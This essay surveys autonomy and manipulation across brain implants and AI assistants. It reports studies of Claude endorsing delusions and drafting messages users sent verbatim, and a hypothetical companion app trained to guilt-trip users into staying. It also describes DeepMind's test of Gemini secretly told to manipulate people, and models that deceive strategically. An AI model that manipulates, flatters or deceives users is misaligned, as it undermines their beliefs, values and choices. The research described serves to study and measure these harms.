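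Clinicians can take events such as a wedding or a funeral into account, but an automatic device has no information about them. According to *Effective Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Requires Clinical Expertise*, clinicians who treat OCD judge the effects of stimulation by interacting with the patient, considering the context and drawing on several kinds of knowledge. They adjust the settings gradually until the patient's behavior, emotions and engagement begin to change.

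One researcher suggested that the device could tell patients what it had detected and let them override its response. That might work for a change made a few times a day, but Scangos's patient would have received an alert about every two minutes while she was awake. Some trials let patients switch from adaptive to constant stimulation at any time, which is more practical. But researchers hesitate to give much control to patients with electrodes in the reward circuit, because those patients might overuse the stimulation. A patient who cannot feel the stimulation may also have no reason to think it needs overriding.

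### In the loop or out of it

*The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability* (Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues, 2016) compares two possible implants for epilepsy. One prevents seizures without alerting the patient. The other shows her a traffic light that turns from green to yellow or red as her seizure risk rises, so she can get off her bicycle or come down from a ladder. The second keeps her "in the loop" and gives her more control, but also more responsibility. If she ignores a red light and injures someone, she may be partly to blame.

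A patient outside the loop consented to the implant, but she cannot reasonably be held accountable for a seizure she had no warning of. Responsibility might then fall on the programmer, the manufacturer or the regulator, and may be spread so widely that nobody is accountable. Heart implants already raise this problem. Kellmeyer and colleagues cite studies in which up to 13% of patients with implanted defibrillators received unnecessary shocks because the algorithm had misread their heartbeat. The patients could do nothing to prevent the shocks, and liability was largely unresolved.

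An implant that only predicts and advises can also take over more of a patient's life than she intended. Gilbert asked in a 2015 paper whether predictive brain implants are "a threat to autonomy." The patient still makes the decision, but if she always obeys the implant, she may stop judging risks for herself. She would then be responsible for decisions over which she has little control.

Some patients may feel freer when they don't have to think about their device. Kellmeyer and colleagues cite interviews in which epilepsy patients' willingness to accept a closed-loop system depended on whether it disrupted their daily routines. Someone who can cook dinner without checking a warning light arguably gains control over her evening, even though she has less control over the implant. But in 2016 Kellmeyer and colleagues had too little data to say which kind of system patients prefer. Muñoz and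 colleagues cite a study in which most patients with open-loop stimulators wanted clinicians to have the main control over the settings.

Brown (2019) argues in *Modulating Agency* that asking whether the patient is inside or outside the loop leaves out much of what matters. People have to decide how a device records and classifies brain activity and when it stimulates, and their assumptions affect every later decision. In Scangos's study, researchers chose which symptoms to rate, where to set the threshold and how many bursts to allow. The patient's control depended at least as much on whether she could question those choices as on whether she had a button.

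### Agency shared with a device

Brown builds on the idea of *relational agency*, which the philosopher Sara Goering and colleagues applied to psychiatric brain stimulation in 2017. People usually rely on others to understand their intentions and help carry them out, and on this view a stimulator can help too. Brown describes patients with depression or OCD who cannot always tell whether an action is their own or a side effect of the stimulation. He argues that some of them form "intricate partnerships" with their devices to act at all.

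Critics have asked what kind of relationship such a partnership is. *Deep brain stimulation and relational agency*, a reply to Brown, calls for critical thinking about what it means to relate to something that is more than a prop but not a full fellow agent. *Neuroessentialism in discussions about the impact of closed loop technologies* asks Goering and colleagues for clearer concepts of agency and identity. These requests are fair, because a stimulator that follows a threshold cannot explain its adjustments or change them when the person objects, as a friend helping with a decision can.

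The relational view is more convincing about the people around the patient. *The Role of Family Members in Psychiatric Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* finds that relatives help patients make sense of new experiences and fit them into their life stories, even when the changes are expected and welcome. But the view gives no way to tell help from interference, since an overbearing relative also takes part in a person's decisions.

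### Whether a device can wrong its user

In *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) ask whether a device could itself violate a person's rights over their own mind. They imagine a depressed patient, X, who agrees to an implant with a self-learning algorithm. Her doctors tell her that it will adapt over time, and that they intend it to act on the same serotonin system as her earlier medication. Months later, the device detects the start of a depressive episode and stimulates her dopamine reward circuits. The episode does not develop, but X becomes euphoric and impulsive and has less control over herself.

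Tesink and colleagues argue that her consent may not have covered this. Agreeing to an adaptive device does not mean agreeing to everything it might do, just as a surgeon with permission to remove a cyst may not carry out a second procedure because it seems useful.

A right, however, normally protects a person against other moral agents. Lightning can trigger a seizure without violating anyone's rights. Tesink and colleagues therefore adopt an undemanding account on which a system can be a minimal moral agent if it is autonomous, interactive and adaptive, even without consciousness. They acknowledge that many philosophers reject this account. They then consider how such a device might be related to its user:

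- If X and the device are two separate agents, the device can violate her rights much as another person could.
- If the device has become part of X's own agency, the euphoria is like a memory that comes to mind uninvited, and there is nobody else to violate her rights.
- If they are a hybrid that sometimes acts as one agent and sometimes as two, the answer depends on which was happening at the time, and that may be very hard to establish.

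On the one-agent view, the more deeply a device shapes someone's motives, the stronger the case for calling it part of the person, and the less their rights protect them from it. Tesink and colleagues recognize that this could leave people with too little protection and suggest that other safeguards may have to take over.

Tesink and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that neither the designer nor the doctor probably violated X's rights, because neither controlled the device's decision. Someone allowed the algorithm to stimulate the reward circuits. They reject a rule that the device must consult a doctor before doing something new, since waiting could be dangerous in an emergency. But engineers could prevent the device from stimulating certain brain areas, as clinicians already set the minimum and maximum current for adaptive DBS. If the manufacturer of X's implant left out such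 a limit, we can hold the manufacturer responsible without deciding whether the implant is a moral agent.

Current devices hardly raise the question of who is in control. Kellmeyer and colleagues would say a learning device has some autonomy if its engineers cannot fully predict its behavior, but a device that works like a thermostat has none. The depression implant that Scangos and colleagues used is of the second kind.

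### What clinical studies leave out

Clinical studies have collected little evidence that would help settle these disputes. Haag, Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology*, reviewed 66 clinical studies published up to November 2023. Only one included a dedicated assessment of ethical issues, and none evaluated how the device affected core aspects of patients' identity. Five examined how patients decided whether to take part, beyond reporting that they had consented.

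Missing quality-of-life data is a more serious problem in these studies than a missing ethics section. A medical paper can be ethically sound without discussing ethics, and most of the studies concerned epilepsy or movement disorders, where identity may not seem relevant. But only 15 studies reported patients' quality of life after treatment, and only nine reported it beforehand. Mood can change during treatment even when the device targets seizures. In one epilepsy study, 9.8% of patients had suicidal thoughts or behavior, most of them with a history of depression. Another found no significant difference in such events between active and sham stimulation, which is some evidence that the stimulation did not cause them.

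The studies also provide little evidence on whether patients feel freer. Three reported that patients did not notice the system, and three others reported that patients could tell when it was on. A patient who does not notice a device may be free of a burden or just unaware of what the device is doing, and researchers can find out which only by asking further questions.

### Delegating to an AI assistant

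An AI assistant also adjusts its behavior to the person using it. Unlike Scangos's patient, though, the user sees every reply and usually decides whether to act on it, which seems to keep the user firmly in the loop.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how much control users keep, using an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team considers a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that do not reflect their own values, or acts against those values. Because a conversation rarely shows what the user did next, the team mainly rated the *potential* for each kind of disempowerment.

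| Kind of potential | In the forest example | What the researchers found in conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The person comes to believe that the forest is only scrubland | Claude endorsed stories of persecution and grandiose spiritual identities, with words such as "CONFIRMED" |
| Value judgment distortion | The person cares about the forest but feels pressed to put economic needs first | Claude called other people "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do about the relationship |
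| Action distortion | The person asks for a public comment, and the draft does not reflect their position | Claude wrote personal messages that users appeared to send word for word |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which the researchers treated as a risk factor rather than as disempowerment. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle, health and wellness than in technical ones.

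In conversations of 50 to more than 100 exchanges, some users asked for romantic messages and received exact wording, emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours." They sent the text with few or no changes and came back for the next message. Other users called Claude "Master" or "guru," asked permission for basic decisions and wrote things like "you know better than me." These users were in the loop, since they handled every message, but many of them seem to have made few of the decisions.

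The researchers also found some actual harm. Some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed and acted on them. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, saying "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition." This regret is better evidence than a rating by another AI model, because the users themselves concluded that the messages did not express what they wanted to say. Such reports probably miss many cases, since most people have no reason to go back and tell an assistant how a message turned out.

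In a separate set of conversations that users had submitted with feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around that time, but the researchers do not conclude that the models caused the increase. Different people may have started submitting feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

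In the same feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than the baseline, for all three kinds. This does not establish that users were rewarding the disempowering replies, since people may be more grateful for help with a breakup than with a spreadsheet. But a second test provides similar evidence. On prompts the researchers created, a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes rated the more disempowering reply higher, and it did not reliably discourage such replies. A developer who trains an assistant on users' approval could therefore make it more likely to take over users' decisions.

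### When deference and lost skills disempower people

Sharma and colleagues hold that deferring to others or losing a skill disempowers people only if it distorts their beliefs, or makes their judgments or actions less true to their values. Children can defer to their parents, and adults can choose to give someone else authority over them, without being disempowered. A sailor who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but is no less empowered.

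The medical cases support them up to a point. A Parkinson's patient who leaves the settings to a clinician still decides what the treatment is for, and can tell whether walking has become easier. Letting an expert or a device handle the details does not reduce the patient's control over their own life.

The GPS example works for similar reasons. The sailor chooses the destination and will eventually notice if the boat arrives somewhere else. A message to a partner is different, because writing it is often how people work out what they want to say. A man who asks an assistant to write it may receive a fluent message expressing a view he hadn't formed. If it sounds reasonable, he may adopt that view without having one of his own to compare it with.

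Sharma and colleagues allow for this by saying that losing a skill is disempowering when people need that skill to see the world accurately, sense what matters to them or act on it. Their general claim holds, but the GPS comparison makes it sound more reassuring than it is. The exception covers much of what people do when they manage a relationship, one of the areas where the researchers found the highest rates.

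Their definition also concerns what happens to a person in a given situation, not what the person remains able to do. Suppose two people each send an apology that an assistant wrote, and each apology fits its sender's values. One of them could have rejected a bad draft, while the other has stopped judging drafts. By this definition they are equally empowered today. If an update then makes the assistant as flattering as GPT-4o was in April 2025, only the first is likely to notice. People can safely lose the ability to do many things for themselves, but they need to keep enough judgment to recognize a bad result and resume making the decision themselves.

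The study's researchers count a conversation as having potential for value distortion when the user delegates a moral judgment, though they acknowledge that such deference may be harmless. Some of the people they counted may have wanted a second opinion and then made up their own minds, and some of those who called Claude "Master" may have been playing a role. But the researchers examined conversations one at a time, so they would miss someone who gives up a little more judgment in each of a hundred ordinary chats. The share of people who are actually disempowered could therefore be lower or higher than the reported rates.

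## Influence that gives reasons and influence that bypasses them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics that a man might try after failing to persuade a woman to change her plans. He might charm her, exaggerate, nag, make her feel guilty, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. People ordinarily call all of these manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what the tactics have in common, and some think no definition covers them all.

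### One message and three definitions

Suppose a woman who lives alone tells a companion app that she is going to bed. The app replies, "Already? Last night you said you felt awful after we stopped talking." She did say that, and she stays for another half hour. The model learned to write messages like this one, without any employee scripting them, because the company rewarded it for long conversations and such messages kept people talking.

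*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it.

By this definition, whether the app manipulates the woman depends on what she knows. She can see the message and may notice that it makes her feel guilty, but she cannot see why she received it. If she found out that the company rewards its model for keeping her talking, she could take that into account. Susser and colleagues would then say that an attempt to manipulate her had failed, because an influence that people know about becomes an ordinary part of their decision. That seems too optimistic, since the woman might well stay even if the app displayed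 a warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss, yet people still count them as manipulation.

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, first describes manipulation broadly, as getting a person to do something they were not initially inclined to do. His fuller theory is that the manipulator tries to get the other person to make a mistake, which can be a false belief, a misplaced desire or an emotion that does not suit the situation. On this view, the app's message is manipulative if it makes the woman feel guilt or dread that her situation does not warrant, even if she can see that it is a guilt trip. The theory also explains why telling a man who forgot his daughter's birthday that she cried need not be manipulative, since his guilt may suit the situation.

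But somebody has to decide which emotions suit the situation. If the woman does feel awful on nights when she leaves early, the message reminds her of something relevant. Noggle's theory also depends on the manipulator's own standards. Irving manipulates Tonya by trying to make her feel what *he* considers inappropriate, but the app has no standards for what the woman ought to feel.

The philosopher Michael Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that Noggle's theory "fails where it matters most." He proposes instead that manipulation is careless influence, in which the manipulator picks a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the other person good reasons. For example, a politician might sincerely believe that voters should be afraid, and show them gruesome pictures because such pictures win votes. He is not trying to lead anyone into what he sees as a mistake, but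 he does not care whether the pictures are good evidence.

Klenk's account most firmly classes the app's bedtime message as manipulative, even though the woman noticed its pull, its content was true, and nobody meant her harm. Training favored the message because it prolonged conversations, and would have favored a groundless message just as readily if it had the same effect. The drawback of the account is that many harmless influences also work without giving reasons, such as a lullaby that a father picks because it puts his child to sleep.

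Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation always harms autonomy, even when it helps people reach their own goals, because it harms the process of deciding. Klenk and Hancock reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether a manipulative technology reduces autonomy. Much of this disagreement disappears if we distinguish autonomy in a single decision from autonomy over a whole life. The app interfered with the woman's decision to go to bed. One late night does not stop her from governing her own life, but a year of them might.

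### Manipulation without a manipulator

Theories of manipulation that require intent are hard to apply to software. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) gives the example of A/B testing, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to random groups of users and keeps the one that performs better. If the company automates this process, a designer who only wanted a "good" page may end up with one that exploits its visitors, even though nobody chose to exploit them.

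The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a crowded subway car to argue that some influence being unavoidable does not justify manipulation. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into each other, but that does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door. The same reply seems to apply to a developer who argues that, because every page and every answer has to present things in some way, it can hardly be wrong to use the way that works.

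In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Micah Carroll and colleagues analyze manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an *incentive* to change people if changing them increases its reward in training, as it does for the companion app. Having this incentive does not show that the model has learned to act on it. A model can also manipulate without this incentive, by imitating manipulative people in its training text.

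Carroll and colleagues judge *intent* by whether the system acts as if it were pursuing the incentive. Developers could check this by training a second version of the app with a reward that ignores conversation length. If the bedtime messages disappeared, that would be good evidence that the first version sent them because they kept people talking. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users showed the kind of selectivity this check is meant to detect, encouraging harmful behavior mainly in the users who rewarded it.

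Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, draw a similar line for deception. They distinguish a model that sometimes makes things up at random from one that can give true answers but misleads people when its rewards or instructions favor doing so, and they call only the second *strategic* deception. They also list three reasons a model's output might look persuasive or deceptive: its original training text contained examples, later training rewarded the behavior, or a prompt asked for it. The right fix depends on the reason, since changing the reward will not fix a problem that came from an app operator's instructions.

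*Covertness* concerns whether people know how a system is trying to change them. If they know and go along with it, Carroll and colleagues would call it persuasion. But awareness comes in degrees. Most people know that apps compete for their attention, but few could identify the sentence that kept them up late using one. *Harm* is even harder to establish because it requires knowing what would have happened otherwise and what is good for the person. Carroll and colleagues leave harm out of their definition and call a system manipulative if it acts as if it were intentionally and covertly pursuing an incentive to change someone.

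### The puzzle of the electrode

Brain stimulation is a hard case for all of these definitions. When a clinician raises the current, a depressed patient may feel better without having considered any reason to. If bypassing a person's reasoning were enough for manipulation, every successful treatment of this kind would be manipulation. Klenk's account has the same difficulty, because electrical stimulation works without regard to reasons.

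A speaker can manipulate people without bypassing their reasoning. A politician with no religious beliefs may quote the Bible to devout voters so that they will conclude he shares their values. This tactic relies on their reasoning, because it works only if they draw that conclusion. A chatbot that picks true examples because they fit what the user already believes also relies on the user's reasoning.

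Bypassing is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. One could limit the idea to extreme methods such as hypnosis or subliminal advertising, as people commonly imagine them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this would exclude all ten of Irving's tactics.

### Whether the route into the mind matters

The philosopher Neil Levy defends a *parity principle*, which holds that changing someone's surroundings is ethically on a par with changing their brain, to the extent that the same reasons for concern apply to both. If brain stimulation is troubling because it can change what people want without their noticing, then a casino designed to keep people gambling is troubling for the same reason. The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel think it matters whether an influence works through perception or acts directly on the brain. People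 have most control over influences they perceive, because they can think about what they see and hear. An electric current applied to the brain can change their mood without first giving them anything to think about.

An experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows that influence can bypass the senses without bypassing judgment. Two people told a third whether to rotate a falling block in a game like Tetris, using stimulation that bypassed the eyes and made the third person see a flash of light. The senders sometimes gave false signals on purpose, so the receiver still had to decide whether to believe the flash.

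Conversely, a spoken sentence can have an effect that the listener never examines. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of people survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Bublitz and Merkel seem right that the opportunity to evaluate an influence matters, and Levy seems right that its physical route doesn't matter in itself. In practice, people have that opportunity less often with an electric current than with a sentence, so the current deserves more initial suspicion.

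This dispute has affected proposals for a right to *mental integrity*, which would protect people against interference with their minds. Broad versions give people mastery over their own mental states, which nobody has, since most thoughts arrive uninvited. A harsh remark from a parent can also change someone's state of mind without violating any right. On a narrower view, a technology threatens mental integrity only if it both bypasses a person's reasoning and reliably leaves them alienated from their own mental states.

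The narrower view separates mental integrity from both consent and autonomy. A Parkinson's patient may agree to brain stimulation, become able to do what she cares about most, and still find that some of her feelings seem foreign. She has gained autonomy but lost some mental integrity, even though she consented. A patient whose doctor misinformed her has lost some autonomy, but her feelings may still seem entirely her own.

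However, alienation is a poor test of manipulation. The man in Tübingen who asked to be "a little happier" does not seem to have found his happiness foreign, and people whose chatbots agree with everything they say tend to think the chatbots are unbiased. Clinicians have good reason to look for a problem when patients feel alienated, but they cannot rule one out just because patients feel fine.

### When somebody else controls the implant

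Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*, consider what happens if the current stays the same but an unauthorized person controls it. They call this "brainjacking." They knew of no such attack on a brain stimulator, though there were documented attacks on insulin pumps and pacemakers. They imagine three patients who each agreed to DBS:

- Alex has Parkinson's disease. A hacker takes over his stimulator and can switch it off.
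- Betty has severe anorexia, and stimulation seems to help her eat. She becomes reluctant to continue because she sees the anorexia as part of who she is. Her worried parents wonder whether they could take control of the device.
- Carl also has Parkinson's disease, but stimulation makes him hypersexual, so he uses it only at home. A hacker turns it on while he is in town, and he sexually harasses someone.

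If the hacker switches off Alex's device, Alex loses what Pugh and colleagues call *practical autonomy*, the ability to carry out his plans. His *decisional autonomy*, the ability to make decisions in light of his own desires and plans, may be unaffected. A hacked pacemaker could do similar damage. A hacked brain implant is distinctively dangerous because it can also affect the desires on which people base their decisions, as it does with Carl.

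Theories of autonomy differ on Betty's case. *Internalist* theories hold that a desire is a person's own if she endorses it on reflection. If Betty's parents secretly stimulated her and she then endorsed her new wish to eat, she would be eating autonomously. On *externalist* theories, where the desire came from also matters, and Betty might reject it if she learned how her parents had produced it. Without choosing between the theories, Pugh and colleagues conclude that unauthorized control could strengthen some aspects of a person's autonomy while violating others.

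That conclusion does not make the parents' plan a good one. If anorexia has left Betty unable to decide about treatment, her doctors can assess this openly, and she can dispute their assessment. Secret stimulation would deprive her of that chance whether or not it made her a better judge of her own interests.

After the attack, Carl no longer knows whether he is his "right self," or whether he can be responsible for anything he does while a hacker might be in control. Pugh and colleagues connect this to a tradition in political philosophy in which freedom is the absence of domination. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could give one at any time. Similarly, the possibility of an attack might make a patient less free. Pugh and colleagues also ask whether using a closed-loop algorithm the patient agreed to is always more respectful than a well-meaning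 intrusion.

A developer can likewise change an assistant overnight without asking its users. Users are much less exposed than Carl, who cannot remove his electrodes, because they can stop using the assistant. But this protects them only if they notice the change.

Bublitz and Merkel give other people a larger role in undermining autonomy than Pugh and colleagues do. Pugh and colleagues quote a 2009 passage in which Bublitz and Merkel write of manipulated people that "it is not the means that render them nonautonomous" but someone else's illegitimate infringement of their rights. This goes too far, since an illness can undermine autonomy with nobody else involved. But it does identify the difference between Carl at home and Carl in town, since the stimulation has the same effect on his desires in both places but he has agreed to it only at home.

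### What has to be added to bypassing

Consent explains most of the difference between treatment and manipulation. The patient weighs the reasons for an operation before any current bypasses their reasoning, so accepting the bypass is their own decision. People can also consent to being influenced this way by words. If a man who is nervous about a job interview asks an assistant for a pep talk, he wants encouragement that leaves out his weaknesses, and the assistant does nothing wrong by providing it.

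Consent has to cover the kind of influence that follows, as Tesink and colleagues argued about adaptive implants. The woman with the companion app may have accepted terms of service that mentioned personalization, but that does not mean she agreed to let the app make her feel guilty about going to sleep.

Disclosure is necessary for consent but gives limited protection by itself. A patient who knows that stimulation can cause elation may ask his wife to watch for it, but knowing does not stop him from becoming elated, just as recognizing a guilt trip does not always stop the guilt.

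Losing the ability to make sound decisions is more serious, but a person can choose even this. Pugh and colleagues discuss a real patient who could barely move without stimulation and became manic with it. While he was still competent, his doctors asked him to choose between remaining bedridden and living in a psychiatric ward with the stimulator on, and he chose the stimulator. Pugh and colleagues compare him to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without swimming to his death. The man gave up his competence to make particular decisions in exchange for a life he preferred as a whole. His earlier choice made the treatment legitimate, but anything he agreed to while manic would need a different justification.

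Combining these points with Klenk's account gives a workable definition. Influence is manipulative when a person or a training process selects it for its effect on someone, without regard to whether it gives them good reasons, and the person influenced has not knowingly accepted this kind of influence while able to judge it. By this definition, the app's bedtime message and the irreligious politician's influence are manipulative, but the pep talk and ordinary DBS are not. A stimulator that unexpectedly makes a patient gamble has a harmful side effect, but it is not manipulative because nobody selected the stimulation to produce that effect.

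### Google DeepMind's experiment

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the largest direct test of AI manipulation. It separates two kinds of harm. *Process harm* is the wrong of trying to get around someone's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. *Outcome harm* occurs when the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person. The EU's AI Act, by comparison, bans manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

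The team ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK (3,590), the US (3,749) and India (2,762). The topics were public policy, investing and health supplements. Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on a policy or on which of two supplements they preferred. In the investing studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

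- The first group read information cards that favored one side.
- The second group chatted for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. The instructions also told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- The third group chatted with the same model, but its secret instructions told it to use specific manipulative tactics.

Afterward, participants gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it. They could sign a petition, donate part of a bonus of about three dollars, invest a smaller bonus, or give up part of their bonus for a trial of a supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers explained this at the end.

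The table shows the percentage of each group with each outcome. "Switched" covers only people who started on the opposite side from the cards or the model. "Became firmer" covers the rest, and means they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a secret goal | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched | 31 | 46 | 49 |
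| Policy: became firmer | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: would sign a petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Investing: switched | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Investing: became firmer | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Investing: asked to see an adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Investing: invested the bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health: switched | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: became firmer | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
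| Health: paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

On policy and investing, both versions of the model changed more opinions than the cards did. They also got more people to sign petitions and invest their bonuses, but the differences in donations and requests for a financial adviser could be due to chance. On health, the version with only a secret goal did worse than the cards at making people firmer in their views. The version told to manipulate got more people to switch views than either the cards or the other version, but did not reliably change what people did.

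The comparison with the cards measures what Akbulut and colleagues call *persuasive* efficacy, which includes the effects of honest argument, so it is not a measure of manipulation. Unlike a card, a conversation can answer questions and explain how a fund works, and they suggest that this may be why the model did so well on investing. They did not measure whether anyone ended up with a worse opinion or investment, so the study's evidence about outcome harm is indirect.

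Results differed between countries, and India stood out most. Participants there were more likely to sign or donate on policy and health, but fewer of them became firmer in their views. These comparisons combine all three groups, including the people who only read cards, so they may reflect a general willingness to sign or donate more than a particular susceptibility to AI.

Participants were also poor at recognizing what the model was doing. In the policy studies, two versions of the model had secret instructions to push people toward one side, and one of these was also told to manipulate them. When participants rated whether the model's main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves, the version told to manipulate averaged 3.50 out of 5 and the other averaged 3.64.

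### Why more manipulative language did not mean more success

Akbulut and colleagues had another AI model check the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the version with only a secret goal. Despite this difference, the two versions were about equally successful at changing opinions on policy.

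The version that produced the 8.8% figure still had a side to argue for, so the figure does not measure how often an ordinary assistant manipulates people. In separate conversations with simulated users, a model told simply to help the person decide used a cue in 1.9% of its replies.

Some of the tactics may backfire, which would help explain the lack of a difference. People were less likely to change their minds or act in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their minds where it vilified a group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. But these are only correlations, and the cause could run the other way. A model may appeal to guilt because a stubborn participant has already rejected its arguments.

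Emotional pressure does not always backfire. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people talked to chatbots with different personalities about giving to charity. Those who talked to pessimistic chatbots felt worse and considered the chatbots less trustworthy and less competent, but they tended to donate more. This result is tentative because the chatbots' overall personalities had no clear effect on donations, but it suggests that disliking a chatbot may not protect people much against its influence.

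Measurement error may also hide a connection. The AI model that counted the cues agreed with experts on 94.8% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57.3% of a set chosen to be difficult. It recorded only whether a cue was present, and a single well-placed threat may influence a person more than several clumsy ones.

The most likely explanation, though, is that both versions could present only one side of the case, which is a powerful way to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues cite research by Hackenburg and colleagues in which the amount of factual information in a model's replies mattered more for political persuasion than personalization did. One-sidedness, which also mattered more than flattery in the experiments on sycophancy, was not among the eight cues. By Klenk's standard, a model that avoids all eight still manipulates people if it selects facts solely because they are effective.

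## Repeated use, dependence and stopping

The participants in Google DeepMind's experiment each had a single conversation, but many people talk to an assistant every day, and a patient may carry a brain stimulator for life. Research on addiction gives a reason to doubt that people benefit from whatever they keep coming back to, because they can go on pursuing something after they have stopped enjoying it. Meta's researchers assumed such a benefit when they took users' return the following week as evidence that heart emojis measured lasting satisfaction.

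### Liking and wanting

*Liking* is the pleasure an experience gives, and *wanting* is the drive to seek it again. They usually go together, but *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments that separated them by changing the activity of the brain chemical dopamine in rats. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, so researchers can judge from a rat's face whether it likes its food. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in key reward regions still licked their lips when researchers put sugar water in their mouths, but they had lost the drive to get it and never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system, rats worked harder for food and ate more of it without showing any more sign of liking it. These results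 contradicted the view, held by most scientists in the 1980s, that dopamine produced pleasure.

Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on these results. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreact to anything associated with the drug, and this sensitivity can last for years. Wanting therefore grows while liking stays the same or declines. In one study they cite, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless but kept pressing the cocaine button more often.

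An older theory holds that addicted people take drugs mainly to escape the distress of withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge agree that many do, but point out that people also relapse months after the distress has ended. They also stress that most people who try a drug never become addicted. Even among those who try heroin, only 25 to 40% do.

"Wanting" in this technical sense is an urge, often set off by a cue. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* distinguishes it from ordinary wanting, which rests on memory and on what a person expects an action to achieve. A smoker can feel an urge for a cigarette while wanting, in the ordinary sense, to quit. The urge threatens autonomy when it overrides the considered wish, as it does for Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

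### A patient who asked others to take the device away

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. She had received it for chronic pain and could adjust the current herself with a dial. Soon after the operation, she noticed that stimulation also produced erotic sensations, which were strongest when she kept the current at 75% of the maximum and added short bursts at full strength.

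Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the journal's account of what followed. At the worst stage, the woman stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and hygiene. She developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current, even though stimulation had made her heart race several times. Over two years, she also had frequent anxiety attacks and became almost completely inactive. At times she begged someone to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back.

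Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. Their case supports this, but it does not clearly separate wanting from liking, because the woman enjoyed the sensations, at least at first. The best evidence that she was conflicted is that she asked others to keep the device from her, which she would have had no reason to do if she simply preferred stimulation to family life.

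Unlike most of the devices described so far, hers also gave her immediate control over a rewarding current. The man in Tübingen asked for a higher voltage too, but a neurologist had to approve it and refused. A companion app is more like the woman's dial, because it is available all day and the user can return to it without anyone else's approval.

### An adjustable dose of friendliness

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether liking and wanting diverge in people who talk to a friendly AI. They needed to vary the AI's friendliness in small steps, as a pharmacologist varies a dose.

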